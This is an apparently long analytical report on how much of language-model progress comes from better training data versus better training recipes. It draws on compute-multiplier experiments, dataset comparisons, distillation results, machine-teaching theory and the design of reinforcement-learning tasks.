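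The gap also doesn't set an upper limit on how much data contributed. Gundlach and colleagues kept the training data the same and compared losses, while Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict Wikipedia and newspapers. Training on text that resembles exam questions can raise exam scores a lot while barely improving either measure.

### The case for data

In his August 2025 essay, Millidge argues that data accounts for a large part of what forecasters had called algorithmic progress. In his experience, few new algorithms have had a large effect. The main recent exceptions were reinforcement learning with automatic graders and mid-training, a stage after ordinary pretraining that uses more carefully chosen text, and both depend heavily on their data. He compares Qwen3, released in 2025, with Meta's Llama 2 from 2023. Their architectures and training setups are almost identical, but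 Qwen3 is far better, and he attributes nearly all of the difference to larger datasets aimed more directly at the skills that benchmarks test. He also notes that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply human-made training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, most of it, as far as he could tell, from large AI developers.

The Qwen3 example is suggestive, but part of the improvement came from the extra compute needed to train on a larger dataset. Spending on human-made data shows that developers expect it to help, but gives little evidence of how much it does. Epoch AI finds the argument plausible but notes that some studies found very fast progress even after trying to exclude distilled models and synthetic data. However, models kept improving in the year before the post without much growth in training compute. Better data can explain this more easily than algorithms whose benefits appear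 only with more compute.

Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), tries to divide one well-documented gain among its sources. Karpathy's nanochat, a small open-source project, can train a model that matches GPT-2 on the CORE benchmarks for about $73, while training GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving could be the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from software that uses the hardware more fully, and 8 from better data. Only the hardware figure comes from a measured trend. He chose the others to make the product right, and he says he is no expert and did not check the details.

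Amodei has guessed that algorithmic progress is now worth about a factor of 4 a year, which over seven years would be about 16,000. Byrnes also suspects that company insiders count some gains twice in estimates like this. For example, suppose a company buys more chips, and utilization falls from 60% to 40% on the larger cluster. If engineers get it back to 60%, the company may record a compute multiplier of 1.5. An outsider who has already counted the new chips at 60% utilization would then count the same gain again.

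Millidge proposed a direct test in which models are trained with old and new recipes on both old and new data, using the same amount of compute. He said he would bet that the datasets had contributed more.

### Seven recipes and seven datasets

Patel and Han published an extended version of this experiment in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one open model recipe and one public dataset. The recipes range from GPT-2 to AI2's OLMo-2. The datasets range from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered collection of web text. They trained models at five budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP and scored them on OLMES. At each budget, they tried several model sizes and chose the one with the lowest loss on held-out text from the same dataset. All runs used the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

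At 10^19 FLOP, the compute multiplier was 12.0 for the change in data and 3.7 for the change in recipe. Patel and Han describe the gain from data as 3.24 times larger, which is the ratio of the two multipliers. Because multipliers multiply together, a log scale compares them more fairly, and on that scale data accounts for about two thirds of the two gains together. Spread over six years, the multipliers are 1.51 a year for data and 1.24 a year for recipes.

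Patel and Han also trained all 49 combinations of recipe and dataset at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP. A simple sum, with a fixed number of points for each recipe and each dataset, explained 88% of the variance in the scores (R² = 0.88). So a better dataset usually helped about as much with an old recipe as with a new one. The other 12% is a mixture of real interactions and noise, which can't be separated because each combination was trained only once.

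The figure for recipes is less certain than the figure for data. A recipe's results depend on its learning rate and other settings, and Patel and Han could search only some of these. For OLMo-2, the newest recipe, they used settings its developers had published for small models, which may have given it an advantage. GPT-NeoX, an older recipe, did better than GPT-2's at all the smaller budgets but worse at 10^19 FLOP, possibly because of noise in the benchmark.

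The factor of 12.0 partly reflects a better fit to the test, because recent filters tend to select text that helps with questions like those in OLMES. But the figure leaves out most of the benefit of more text. OpenWebText has about 9 billion tokens, and at 20 tokens per parameter a run of 10^19 FLOP needs only about 6 billion. A run of 10^21 FLOP would need about 58 billion, so it would have to train on all of OpenWebText more than six times, while UltraFineWeb could supply fresh text throughout.

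### Why the gains do not multiply to 44

If better data and better recipes each saved a fixed factor of compute regardless of the other, changing both would save a factor of 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44. Patel and Han compared the 2019 recipe and dataset directly with the 2025 pair and found a joint gain of 1.57 times a year. That compounds to only about 15 times over six years, with a one-standard-deviation range of about 11 to 20.

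This is consistent with the finding that the effects on the score roughly add up. Suppose the old data and recipe score 40 at 10^19 FLOP, better data adds 6 points at every budget, and a better recipe adds 3. With better data, a model reaches 40 at the budget where the old data and recipe score 34. With both improvements, it reaches 40 at the budget where they score 31.

| Improvement | Old pair's score at the matching budget | Matching budget (FLOP) | Multiplier |
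|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 10^19 | 1 |
| Better recipe | 37 | 3.2 × 10^18 | 3.2 |
| Better data | 34 | 10^18 | 10 |
| Both | 31 | 6.3 × 10^17 | 16 |

The points add exactly, but the joint multiplier is 16 instead of 32 because the old pair's curve in this example is steeper at small budgets, where the last three points correspond to a small change in compute. The multipliers would combine exactly only if scores rose in a straight line against the logarithm of compute. In the real experiment, the gains may also have been smaller at low budgets, where weak models are close to guessing. Patel and Han tested all the combinations at only one budget, so we cannot tell from their results which explanation is right.

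The share of progress due to data therefore depends on the order of the changes. Assume that the 12.0 and the 3.7 both start from the 2019 pair. If the data changes first, it accounts for a factor of 12.0, and the recipe adds a further factor of 1.25. If the recipe changes first, it accounts for a factor of 3.7, and the data adds a further factor of about 4. On a log scale, data's share of the joint gain is 92% in the first case and 52% in the second, with an average of 72%.

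### Dataset comparisons in larger runs

*Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) compared datasets at nearly 5,000 times Patel and Han's largest compute budget. The Nvidia team used the same recipe to train each 8-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens, which took about 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP per model. The table gives the models' average scores over ten benchmarks and, separately, their scores on the two benchmarks where they differed most. CommonsenseQA is a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

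| Dataset | Average of ten | MMLU | CommonsenseQA | Average of the other eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 53.2 | 42.9 | 30.0 | 57.4 |
| DCLM | 57.0 | 53.4 | 44.1 | 59.1 |
| Nemotron-CC, full | 57.8 | 53.0 | 47.7 | 59.7 |
| Nemotron-CC, high-quality part | 60.1 | 59.0 | 55.8 | 60.8 |

The choice of dataset still matters at this scale. All of these datasets date from 2024, yet the best one leads the worst by 7 points. The comparison may understate the effect, because only 73% of the training tokens came from the dataset under test. The rest was the same mixture of code, papers, books, patents and Wikipedia in every run.

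But more than half of the spread comes from MMLU and CommonsenseQA. On the other eight tests, the gap between the best and worst datasets is 3.4 points, and the best leads DCLM by only 1.7. The high-quality part of Nemotron-CC contains about half a trillion tokens of synthetic text, including questions and answers, some of them multiple-choice, that a model wrote from web pages. Such text probably helps most on tests in the same format. Repetition may also have lowered FineWeb-Edu's scores. Without near-duplicates, it has only about 0.2 trillion tokens, so the model saw much of its text several times.

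Recipe changes made a difference of similar size in *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025), a Meta study that trained 64 models, all on the high-quality part of Nemotron-CC. An ordinary transformer with 8 billion parameters, trained on 1 trillion tokens, scored about 62.6 on the same ten tests, 2.5 points above Nvidia's model. Adding Canon layers, which mix each token's internal representation with those of the three tokens before it, raised the score to about 63.6. The total difference from Nvidia's model was 3.5 points, slightly more than the 3.1 points Nvidia gained by replacing DCLM with its own best data.

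Allen-Zhu presents the 2.5 points as evidence of good tuning, but some of the difference may come from the data. Over a quarter of the tokens Nvidia's model trained on came from code, patents and other text that does little to raise scores on these ten tests, while the Meta models trained only on the web dataset. The 1-point gain from Canon layers is a more reliable measurement, because the data was the same with and without them.

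Gains in these scores are also hard to convert into compute multipliers. In the Meta runs, increasing an ordinary transformer from 3 billion to 8 billion parameters raised a similar average by 4.6 points and took about 2.6 times the compute. At that rate, the 3.1-point gap between DCLM and the best Nemotron-CC data is equivalent to about 1.9 times the compute. Nvidia also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, which took about 15 times the compute of the 1-trillion-token run and scored 4.6 points higher. At that rate, the same gap is equivalent to about 6 times the compute. Both conversions are rough, since the tests and data mixtures differ somewhat. The results differ because a small model that has already been trained on a lot of text gains little from more, so matching the effect of better data with more text alone takes much more compute.

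Gundlach and colleagues interpret the DCLM experiments as showing that most older datasets were within a factor of 3 of each other between 10^20 and 10^22 FLOP. Patel and Han found a much larger factor of 12.0 at 10^19 FLOP, and the DCLM team itself claimed a factor of 10 for DCLM-Baseline. In a revised version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues cite Patel and Han and acknowledge that newer datasets such as UltraFineWeb could have had a larger effect.

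Small experiments can also miss gains from better recipes. At 8 billion parameters, the model with Canon layers reached the ordinary model's final MMLU score with 28% fewer tokens, a multiplier of about 1.4. But in an earlier study with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the same layers gave no clear improvement on standard benchmarks. The earlier runs used about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 80 times the largest budget in the experiment by Patel and Han. Allen-Zhu can't say whether longer training or better data explains why the gain appeared in the later runs. If it was the data, part of the value of a better recipe depends on having good training text.

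### Progress with the data held fixed

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in 2024, measures recipe gains in another way. Entrants compete to train a 124-million-parameter model, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a set loss on FineWeb text in the least time on eight GPUs. The dataset never changes, so the gains come from the recipe and from more efficient software. Estimates of the compute behind each record suggest that better software accounts for only about 10% of the speedup and that entrants have cut the compute needed about 30-fold. The contest started from a recipe close to GPT-2's, so one can treat this saving as the progress since 2019, which works out at about 1.6 times a year.

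This is much faster than the 1.24 a year that Patel and Han found for recipes. Over six years, a rate of 1.6 gives a factor of about 17, more than their 12.0 for data. However, contest entrants tune every detail for one model size and one target, and the contest's founder expects that some of their tricks won't work in larger models. Patel and Han used published recipes that developers had designed for a range of sizes. The contest also measures loss, while their experiment used benchmark scores. Comparing the best recipes from an intense contest with ordinary public datasets would be unfair, since people competing equally hard on data would probably have improved it further. Still, whether data ranks above recipes depends on which recipe one chooses for the end of the period.

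Karpathy's reproductions of GPT-2 provide a rough estimate of the gains from better data. He matched the largest GPT-2 model's performance on HellaSwag with under 30 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, and the smallest model's with under 10 billion. By his account, OpenAI had used about 100 billion tokens for the largest model, and it may have used the same number for the smallest. That suggests he needed about 3 times fewer tokens for the largest model and 10 times fewer for the smallest.

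Some of the savings may have come from avoiding repetition, since OpenAI made perhaps ten passes over a smaller dataset. By the formula that the Hugging Face team fitted to repeated text, ten passes over a dataset are worth one pass over about 7.8 times as much fresh text, so repetition should explain only a factor of about 1.3. The larger problems are that nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly how it trained GPT-2, and that HellaSwag is a single test.

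### What the comparisons leave out

Patel and Han's largest run used about 10^19 FLOP, roughly 4 million times less compute than the largest Llama 3 model. They expect careful data selection to matter less in large models, while the results for Canon layers and the transformer suggest that some recipe changes matter more at larger scale. If both are right, recipes account for a larger share of progress at the frontier than at 10^19 FLOP.

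The choice of datasets biases the result in the other direction. Most of the datasets Patel and Han tested are selections from the same web crawl. They did not test text written by paid experts, synthetic data or material from new sources, the improvements Millidge mainly had in mind. Those sources could also keep adding to progress for longer than filtering, because repeated selection from a fixed crawl eventually stops helping.

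None of these experiments covers post-training, although Patel and Han credit RL with many of the gains of the past two years. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved performance as much as using about 10 times the pretraining compute would have. These models also use more computation for each answer. It isn't obvious how to divide this gain between data and algorithms, because developers needed new training methods, tasks with reliable graders, and pretrained models good enough to solve some of the tasks by chance. Removing any one of these might have eliminated most of the gain, so a researcher could attribute nearly all of it to whichever one they tested.

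Finally, a compute multiplier doesn't capture recipe changes that make a large run possible. As models grow, training can become unstable, run out of memory or become very slow because thousands of chips wait for one another. Patel and Han think research on model recipes has contributed mainly by solving these problems. Some of the changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested in their ablations saved little compute but made training more reliable. If GPT-2's recipe failed completely at 10^25 FLOP, no amount of extra compute would let it match a modern run, so the multiplier would have no finite value. Much of the progress that Ho and colleagues attribute to compute may therefore have depended on better recipes, even if those recipes saved little compute in small models.

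## What a perfect dataset would be and how much it could add

Patel and Han measured the factor of 12.0 for data by comparing two existing datasets. Estimating how much a perfect dataset would add to current methods requires comparing the best data in use today with data that nobody has assembled yet. The answer depends mostly on where the new data may come from.

### Four possible sources

For a given model recipe, compute budget and set of tests, the perfect dataset is the permitted dataset that trains the highest-scoring model. The gain is its compute multiplier over the best dataset in use today. There are four natural choices for which datasets to permit.

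| Permitted data | Closest real example | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The best selection of existing text | Filtered web datasets | Skills and facts that nobody has written down |
| The best text people could write | Expert solutions that developers pay for | The writers' time and knowledge |
| The outputs of a stronger model | DistilBERT | The stronger model's abilities |
| Any tokens whatever | Dataset distillation | What the model can store and compute |

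Paid experts can demonstrate skills that no existing document shows, but they write slowly. A trillion tokens is about 750 billion words, and at 1,000 words an hour, 375,000 people working full time would need a year to write them. A stronger model writes much faster, but somebody has to train it first, and its mistakes end up in the data.

Researchers in machine teaching, the study of how to design training data for a known learner, make similar distinctions. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes between teachers who choose from a pool of real examples and those who construct new ones. It also distinguishes between honest teachers and those who may attach false labels.

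### Why "any tokens" is too generous

If any tokens are allowed, the dataset can encode the finished model. The clearest demonstration is dataset distillation, which shrinks a dataset instead of a model. *Dataset Distillation* (Wang, Torralba and colleagues, 2018) replaced the 60,000 handwritten digits of the MNIST collection with 10 synthetic images. A small network trained on those 10 images recognized 94% of the test digits, compared with 99% after training on the full collection.

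To make the images, the researchers repeatedly trained the network on a draft set, measured its error on real digits, and worked backward through the training steps to find how each pixel should change. The resulting images often looked like random noise, and they worked well only for a network with one particular set of starting parameters. For networks with unknown random starting parameters, 100 images gave only 80% accuracy. A later paper, *Soft-Label Dataset Distillation and Text Dataset Distillation* (2019), also optimized the labels, so that one image could count as partly a 3 and partly an 8. Five images, half as many as there are digits, were then enough to reach 90% of the original accuracy.

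Linear regression shows how a dataset can contain the answer. Suppose a model multiplies each of its n inputs by a parameter and adds up the results. The dataset has n examples, each with a different input set to 1 and the others to 0. Each example's label is the value that the matching parameter should have in the finished model. With the right learning rate, one training step sets every parameter to its label, whatever its starting value. Such a dataset is just a list of the finished model's parameters, which somebody must already have worked out.

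Requiring readable text doesn't solve the problem. In *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to paraphrase Wikipedia articles so that ordinary training on the paraphrases would put a QR code in GPT-2's weights. The paraphrases still read like encyclopedia entries, but after GPT-2 trained on them, the code appeared in the signs of the weight changes in a 21-by-21 patch of its output layer. For each paraphrase, the team calculated how much counting it more heavily in training would have moved GPT-2 toward the target, and used that as the paraphrasing model's reward.

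A training set can hold a lot of hidden content of this kind. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry up to 15.6 bits, so a billion tokens can carry about as many bits as a billion parameters stored at 16 bits each. A compute-optimal run for a model of that size uses 20 billion tokens. Nobody knows how closely training could approach an arbitrary set of parameters, but searching for the right tokens would probably take far more compute than training on them. If any tokens are allowed, asking how much a perfect dataset would add amounts to asking how good the best parameters for a model of a given size could be. Knowing this would help little in estimating what better data could do for a developer who doesn't already know those parameters.

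### What a good teacher can save

For simple learners, we can calculate exactly how much well-chosen examples help. In the earlier example, the learner had to find a cutoff between 0 and 1 from numbers labeled "above" or "below". The number of examples it needs to find the cutoff within an allowed error ε depends on who chooses them.

| Who chooses the examples | Examples needed | For ε = 0.001 | For ε = 0.000001 |
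|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | about 1/ε | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| The learner | about log₂(1/ε) | 10 | 20 |
| A teacher who knows the cutoff | 2 | 2 | 2 |

*Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) notes that a learner searching for a cutoff on a number line gets an exponential speedup over random examples if it halves the remaining gap each time. A teacher who knows the cutoff needs to show only two numbers, one just below it and one just above it, no more than ε apart. *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* (2013) points out that a learner that chooses its own examples still has to explore, while a teacher can guide it straight to the cutoff.

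The two examples contain at least as much information as the ten. Each answer to the learner's ten questions provides one bit, while the teacher has to give each number to about three decimal places, which takes about ten bits. The teacher can save the learner the search only because someone has already done it. An expert's worked solution is useful to a language model for much the same reason.

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, turned this idea into a general measure. The teaching dimension of a set of possible rules is the number of examples a teacher needs to identify the rule that is hardest to teach. They require the examples to work for every learner that chooses a rule consistent with them. Otherwise, the teacher and learner could agree on a code, for instance by numbering all the rules and examples in advance and using example 57 to mean rule 57. *Matching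 based Parameters* (2026) notes that some recent papers consider this ban on codes unnatural for certain applications. Dataset distillation in effect uses such a code, since its images are useful only to a network whose starting parameters the teacher knew.

Even without a code, the best data depends on the learner, so a dataset that is perfect for one model recipe may be poor for another. Zhu and colleagues consider a learner that has to find the slope of a line through the origin from a single point. Ordinary least squares finds the right slope from any accurate point. Ridge regression, which penalizes large parameters much as weight decay does, underestimates it. If the true slope is 3 and the penalty is 0.5, the accurate point (1, 3) leads to an estimate of 3/1.5 = 2. For the learner to reach 3, the teacher has to give it the false point (1, 4.5).

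Some rules take many examples to teach, however well the teacher chooses them. Suppose either all of 1,000 items pass a test or exactly one fails. If one fails, the teacher only has to show that item. If all pass, the teacher has to show all 1,000, because any item left out might be the exception. A learner that assumed there were no exceptions until it saw one would need no examples when all the items pass, so changing the learner can help more than any choice of examples.

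*On the Limits of Efficient Teachability* (Servedio, 2001) proved that for one class of fairly short logical formulas, the number of examples needed for teaching grows exponentially with the size of the problem. It also proved that finding the best way to teach a simple class of rules, each defined by two straight boundaries, is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on large cases. Nobody has calculated a teaching dimension for a language model. The theory shows that choosing examples well can, in principle, greatly reduce the number needed, but it gives no estimate for web text.

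### What better data cannot change

A model can store only a limited amount of information from its training text, however good the text is. Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li measured this limit in 2024 by training models on invented biographies, so they knew exactly how many bits of information the text contained. Models of many sizes and designs stored about 2 bits per parameter after about 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit per parameter after 100 exposures. Rounding the parameters to 8 bits each didn't reduce the amount stored, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

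*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimated that GPT-style models trained on random data can store 3.6 bits per parameter. At 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, a billion-parameter model can store about 250 to 450 megabytes. Allen-Zhu and Li think English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of such knowledge, so a model of that size could hold at least a seventh of it.

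These figures depend on the experiment. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per parameter for small transformers trained on random labels. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues argue in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) that most earlier studies trained too briefly and tuned their settings too little. The team trained one-layer transformers on up to 49,920 random facts, with as many as 40,000 passes, and found that the number of facts a model could memorize perfectly grew exponentially with its width. But a wider model also has a larger embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for every entity and relation. In their experiments the table also grew with the number of facts, so the result doesn't mean a whole model can store exponentially more per parameter.

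Using all of this storage takes a lot of compute. One of Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies is about 70 tokens long and contains about 50 bits, based on the number of possible birth dates, cities, universities and so on. At 2 bits per parameter, a billion-parameter model could store 40 million of them. Training on each biography 1,000 times would take 2.8 trillion tokens, or 140 times the compute-optimal amount for a model of that size. A compute-optimal run would therefore end long before facts like these filled the model's storage. A perfect dataset could state the facts more briefly, but training would still have to repeat each one many times.

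The model recipe determines how many exposures a model needs. It also limits a transformer to a fixed amount of computation for each token, so no number of solved examples will teach it to do a very long calculation in a single step. Good data can partly get around this limit by showing the steps, so that the model learns to spread the calculation over many tokens.

The last limit is unpredictability. A model can't learn from any training set which of two equally natural words an author will choose. This unpredictability sets the floor on loss in the scaling law. For Chinchilla, better data that leaves the floor unchanged could lower the predicted loss by at most 8%. The floor applies only to text the model hasn't seen, since a dataset that included the test documents could push the loss below it.

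These limits cap what a model can do but not the compute multiplier. As a model trained on better data approaches the floor, the compute needed to match it with ordinary data grows without bound. The scaling law gives a finite ceiling on the multiplier, about 42, only if model size is fixed and the sole effect of better data is to make each token worth more.

### Karpathy's billion-parameter core

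In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (October 2025), Patel asked Karpathy how large a model would have to be to hold only the core of intelligence. Karpathy guessed about a billion parameters. Such a model would reason well, identify facts it lacked and look them up. He estimated that current state-of-the-art models have around a trillion parameters and attributed much of their size to their training text. He said a random document from a frontier developer's pretraining data is "total garbage", and a model has to be very large to compress so much of it. In his view, most of that compression is memory work, so developers should use intelligent models to cut the training set down to the parts that teach thinking.

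Karpathy's guess is only partly about data. He was imagining models 20 years from now, and elsewhere in the interview he expected hardware, software and algorithms to improve along with datasets. He also thought the small model would probably be distilled from a much better one. Patel found the guess too cautious and asked why the core shouldn't be far smaller than a billion parameters. He noted that gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI with about 20 billion parameters, was already better than the original GPT-4, which he put at more than a trillion. Karpathy replied that a model needs some basic knowledge to think without constantly looking things up.

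Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, predicts that the whole idea is wrong because knowledge is an integral part of thinking. He says a version of himself with the same raw intelligence but much less knowledge would in practice be kind of dumb. He expects a billion parameters to be enough only for the kind of simple tasks a phone might handle. He also suspects that the garbage in training data does something useful, since developers could easily filter it out and apparently haven't, though he says he doesn't know enough to be sure.

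Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments support part of Karpathy's argument. When seven eighths of the training tokens were junk, models that saw each useful fact 100 times stored 20 times less useful knowledge than models trained without junk. Adding a special marker to the start of every useful document reduced the gap to a factor of 2, because the models learned on their own which source contained useful knowledge. Repetition also helped. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the models trained with junk stored only 1.3 times less than the clean models had after 100. A developer can therefore get much of the benefit of a clean dataset by labeling documents with their source or repeating the good ones.

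Removing knowledge also might not save much computation. In the same study, mixture-of-experts models with 32 experts used 8.8% of their parameters for each token but stored only 1.3 times less knowledge than ordinary models of the same total size. A sparse model can therefore hold a lot of facts and still use fairly little computation, although it needs enough memory for all its parameters.

### Learning from a stronger model

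The best evidence on near-perfect data comes from distillation, because a strong teacher model can write as much clean, relevant text as a developer asks for. The two most cited examples, DistilBERT and Microsoft's Phi models, are several years old. Epoch AI estimates that DistilBERT reduced compute by a factor of thirty to forty and suggests, following Millidge, that synthetic data like that used for Phi can reduce it further.

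The first Phi paper, *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023), described a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on about 7 billion tokens of filtered code, plus textbooks and exercises written by GPT-3.5. It solved 50.6% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. StarCoder, a 15.5-billion-parameter model trained on about a trillion tokens, solved 33.6%. By the 6ND rule, Phi's training used over 200 times less compute, even counting its roughly eight passes over the text. But Phi scored only 29% before its final stage of training, on short exercises much like the test problems in form. So some of the factor of 200 comes from training on data that closely matched one benchmark.

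DeepSeek ran a cleaner comparison for its paper on DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter reasoning model released in January 2025. The researchers trained the same open 32-billion-parameter model in two ways. One version learned from about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. The other had to find good solutions by itself over more than 10,000 steps of RL.

| Training method | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
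|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| R1's outputs | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

Both versions had the same architecture and pretraining, so most of the difference comes from what each learned afterward. The smaller model could do much better with good solutions to imitate than it did after its own RL run. As in the cutoff example, the teacher had already done the searching. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is efficient but that going beyond the best existing models may still require stronger base models and larger RL runs.

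The smallest distilled model, with 1.5 billion parameters, bears on the dispute between Karpathy and Mowshowitz. It scored 28.9% on the mathematics test, three times GPT-4o's score. On the science questions, which require much more knowledge, it scored 33.8% and GPT-4o scored 49.9%. So a model not much larger than Karpathy's core can learn to reason well in one field, but this doesn't show that it could in fields where reasoning depends on knowing a lot.

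Later work adapts the teaching to the student through on-policy distillation, in which the student writes an answer and the teacher scores each token by how likely it would have been to write it. Training then concentrates on the student's own mistakes. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compared this with RL, starting from the same 8-billion-parameter model. RL reached 67.6% on AIME 2024 in 17,920 GPU-hours. On-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800 GPU-hours, about a tenth as many, again leaving out the teacher's compute.

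Counting the compute used to train the teacher changes these figures a great deal. If training BERT takes one unit of compute, training DistilBERT takes 0.03. A developer who trains BERT only to make one DistilBERT uses 1.03 units, slightly more than for BERT alone. If the developer makes n students of that size from the same teacher, each one takes 0.03 + 1/n units. That is about 8 times less compute than training BERT for 10 students and 25 times less for 100, and it approaches 33 times less only when n is very large.

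*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, reached a similar conclusion from a large set of training runs. When the teacher already exists or will serve many students, distillation does better than ordinary training only up to a compute budget that rises with the size of the student. Above that budget, ordinary training does just as well. For a single student whose teacher also needs training, ordinary training is usually better. A stronger teacher can produce a worse student if the gap between teacher and student is too large.

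The developer of the world's most capable model has no stronger model to distill, but it can train a very large model that would be too expensive to offer to the public and distill that into a smaller one. Epoch AI thinks there is some chance that OpenAI's o3 was partly distilled from GPT-4.5 in this way. The compute for the larger model then counts toward the smaller model's total, so the gain from the smaller model's excellent data mostly reflects compute used earlier.

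### What the four-month lag of open models shows

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel cites an Epoch AI finding that open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. He argues that competitors can copy data through distillation, by collecting a public model's outputs, but can't copy its training settings and small architecture changes in the same way. If those secrets were driving progress, he reasons, laggards would find it harder to catch up.

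A short lag has other possible explanations. Methods spread through published papers and engineers who change jobs, and several companies may find the same improvement independently. Epoch AI's post points out that easily copied algorithms would also let competitors catch up quickly, and it cites Nathan Lambert's argument that distillation doesn't account for all of Chinese developers' progress in catching up. The gap is also small. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, four months is a factor of about 2.5, which a few medium-sized improvements of any kind could cover.

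A more basic problem is that a model's outputs pass on its abilities whether they came from data, compute or algorithms. R1 became good at mathematics through a large RL run on a large base model, so a smaller model trained on R1's solutions acquires, through data, abilities that originally came from compute and algorithms. The short lag is decent evidence that developers can transfer abilities through data, but much weaker evidence about what created those abilities. A better test would be whether the lag grows when leading developers hide their models' reasoning or limit access to the models.

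### From a multiplier to years and abilities

A compute multiplier can be expressed as the time a developer would otherwise wait for the same gain. If training compute grows by a factor of g each year, a multiplier of m equals ln(m)/ln(g) years of growth. The table assumes that training compute grows fivefold a year. It also shows the result if effective compute, which includes better algorithms and data, grows 15-fold a year, as Ryan Greenblatt estimates in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*

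| Multiplier | Years of compute growth (5-fold a year) | Years of overall progress (15-fold a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 35 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.3 | 2.6 |

The multiplier of 12 assumes that a perfect selection of text would improve on today's best datasets as much as those improved on the datasets of 2019. Nobody has shown that so much improvement is left, and the measurement of the past improvement comes from very small models. A multiplier of 35 corresponds to DistilBERT if the compute used for its teacher model is not counted. The multiplier of 1,000 assumes that ideal text in every subject would help far more than any dataset so far, and no experiment supports it. Time depends on the logarithm of the multiplier, so even this extreme guess corresponds to less than three times as many years as the multiplier of 12.

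Greenblatt also guesses that, for AI systems already close to the best human professionals, a tenfold increase in effective compute would give three times as many copies, each running 1.25 times faster and performing about 1.2 standard deviations better relative to the people in a profession. He bases the 1.2 figure partly on exam results, where GPT-4 did about one standard deviation better than GPT-3.5 with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. He calls the post speculative and gives the number large error bars.

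On this estimate, a multiplier of 12 is worth about 1.3 standard deviations, one of 35 about 1.9, and one of 1,000 is worth 3.6. In a profession of 2 million people, someone two standard deviations above the median ranks around 50,000th. A gain of 1.3 standard deviations would move that person to about 1,000th, and a gain of 3.6 would put them ahead of everyone else.

If the whole gain comes from data, it may not bring the extra copies and speed. Better tokens are most useful in a larger model, which takes more compute to run. A developer could instead train a smaller model and run each copy with less compute, but would lose some of the improvement in quality.

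However large the gain from a perfect dataset, it would come only once. Suppose the dataset multiplies effective compute by 12 when a developer adopts it. If compute keeps growing fivefold a year, effective compute will also grow fivefold over the next year, the same rate as with the old data. The exception would be data that makes the loss fall faster with scale, because its multiplier would keep growing with the compute budget.

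Overall progress might slow down after the jump, because datasets would stop improving. In Patel and Han's experiment, better data was worth a factor of 1.51 a year and better recipes 1.24. With fivefold growth in compute, the three multiply to at most 9.4 a year. Without further gains from data, the figure is 6.2. At 1.51 a year, datasets would normally take six years to improve by a factor of 12, so the perfect dataset would deliver six years of data progress at once.

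Karpathy's idea that each generation of models helps write better data for the next could produce a series of such jumps, because each new model would be a stronger teacher. But each jump would require a model better than the last, and the compute used to train that model and generate its data would count toward the total compute.

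## Tasks and environments as the data of reinforcement learning

In RL, a model learns from its own attempts instead of from existing text, so the developer supplies tasks and uses compute to turn them into training data.

### From attempts to training data

For Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment startups and AI labs. They define a task as an instruction plus a program or model that grades the result, and its environment as whatever the model doing the task can act on. The environment might be a software project with a failing test, where the model has to fix the bug and the grader reruns the tests. It might also be a copy of Excel, where the model has to build a pivot table and the grader compares it with a reference solution.

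In GRPO, a widely used RL method, the model attempts the same task several times, with enough randomness that the attempts differ. The grader gives each attempt a reward, say 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. The difference, called the advantage, determines how much more or less likely the update makes that attempt. If 4 of 16 attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each pass gets an advantage of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the group, even though generating the attempts took just as much compute.

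If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group contains both passes and failures is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

| Success rate p | 16 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 1% | 15% | 47% |
| 10% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 50% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 15% | 47% |

Tasks and compute are therefore complements. At a success rate of 50%, nearly every group of 16 attempts is useful, whereas at 0.1% a developer has to run about 63 groups, or 1,000 attempts, to get one useful group. Extra compute achieves little on tasks with such a low success rate, and good tasks are of no use until a developer runs attempts on them.

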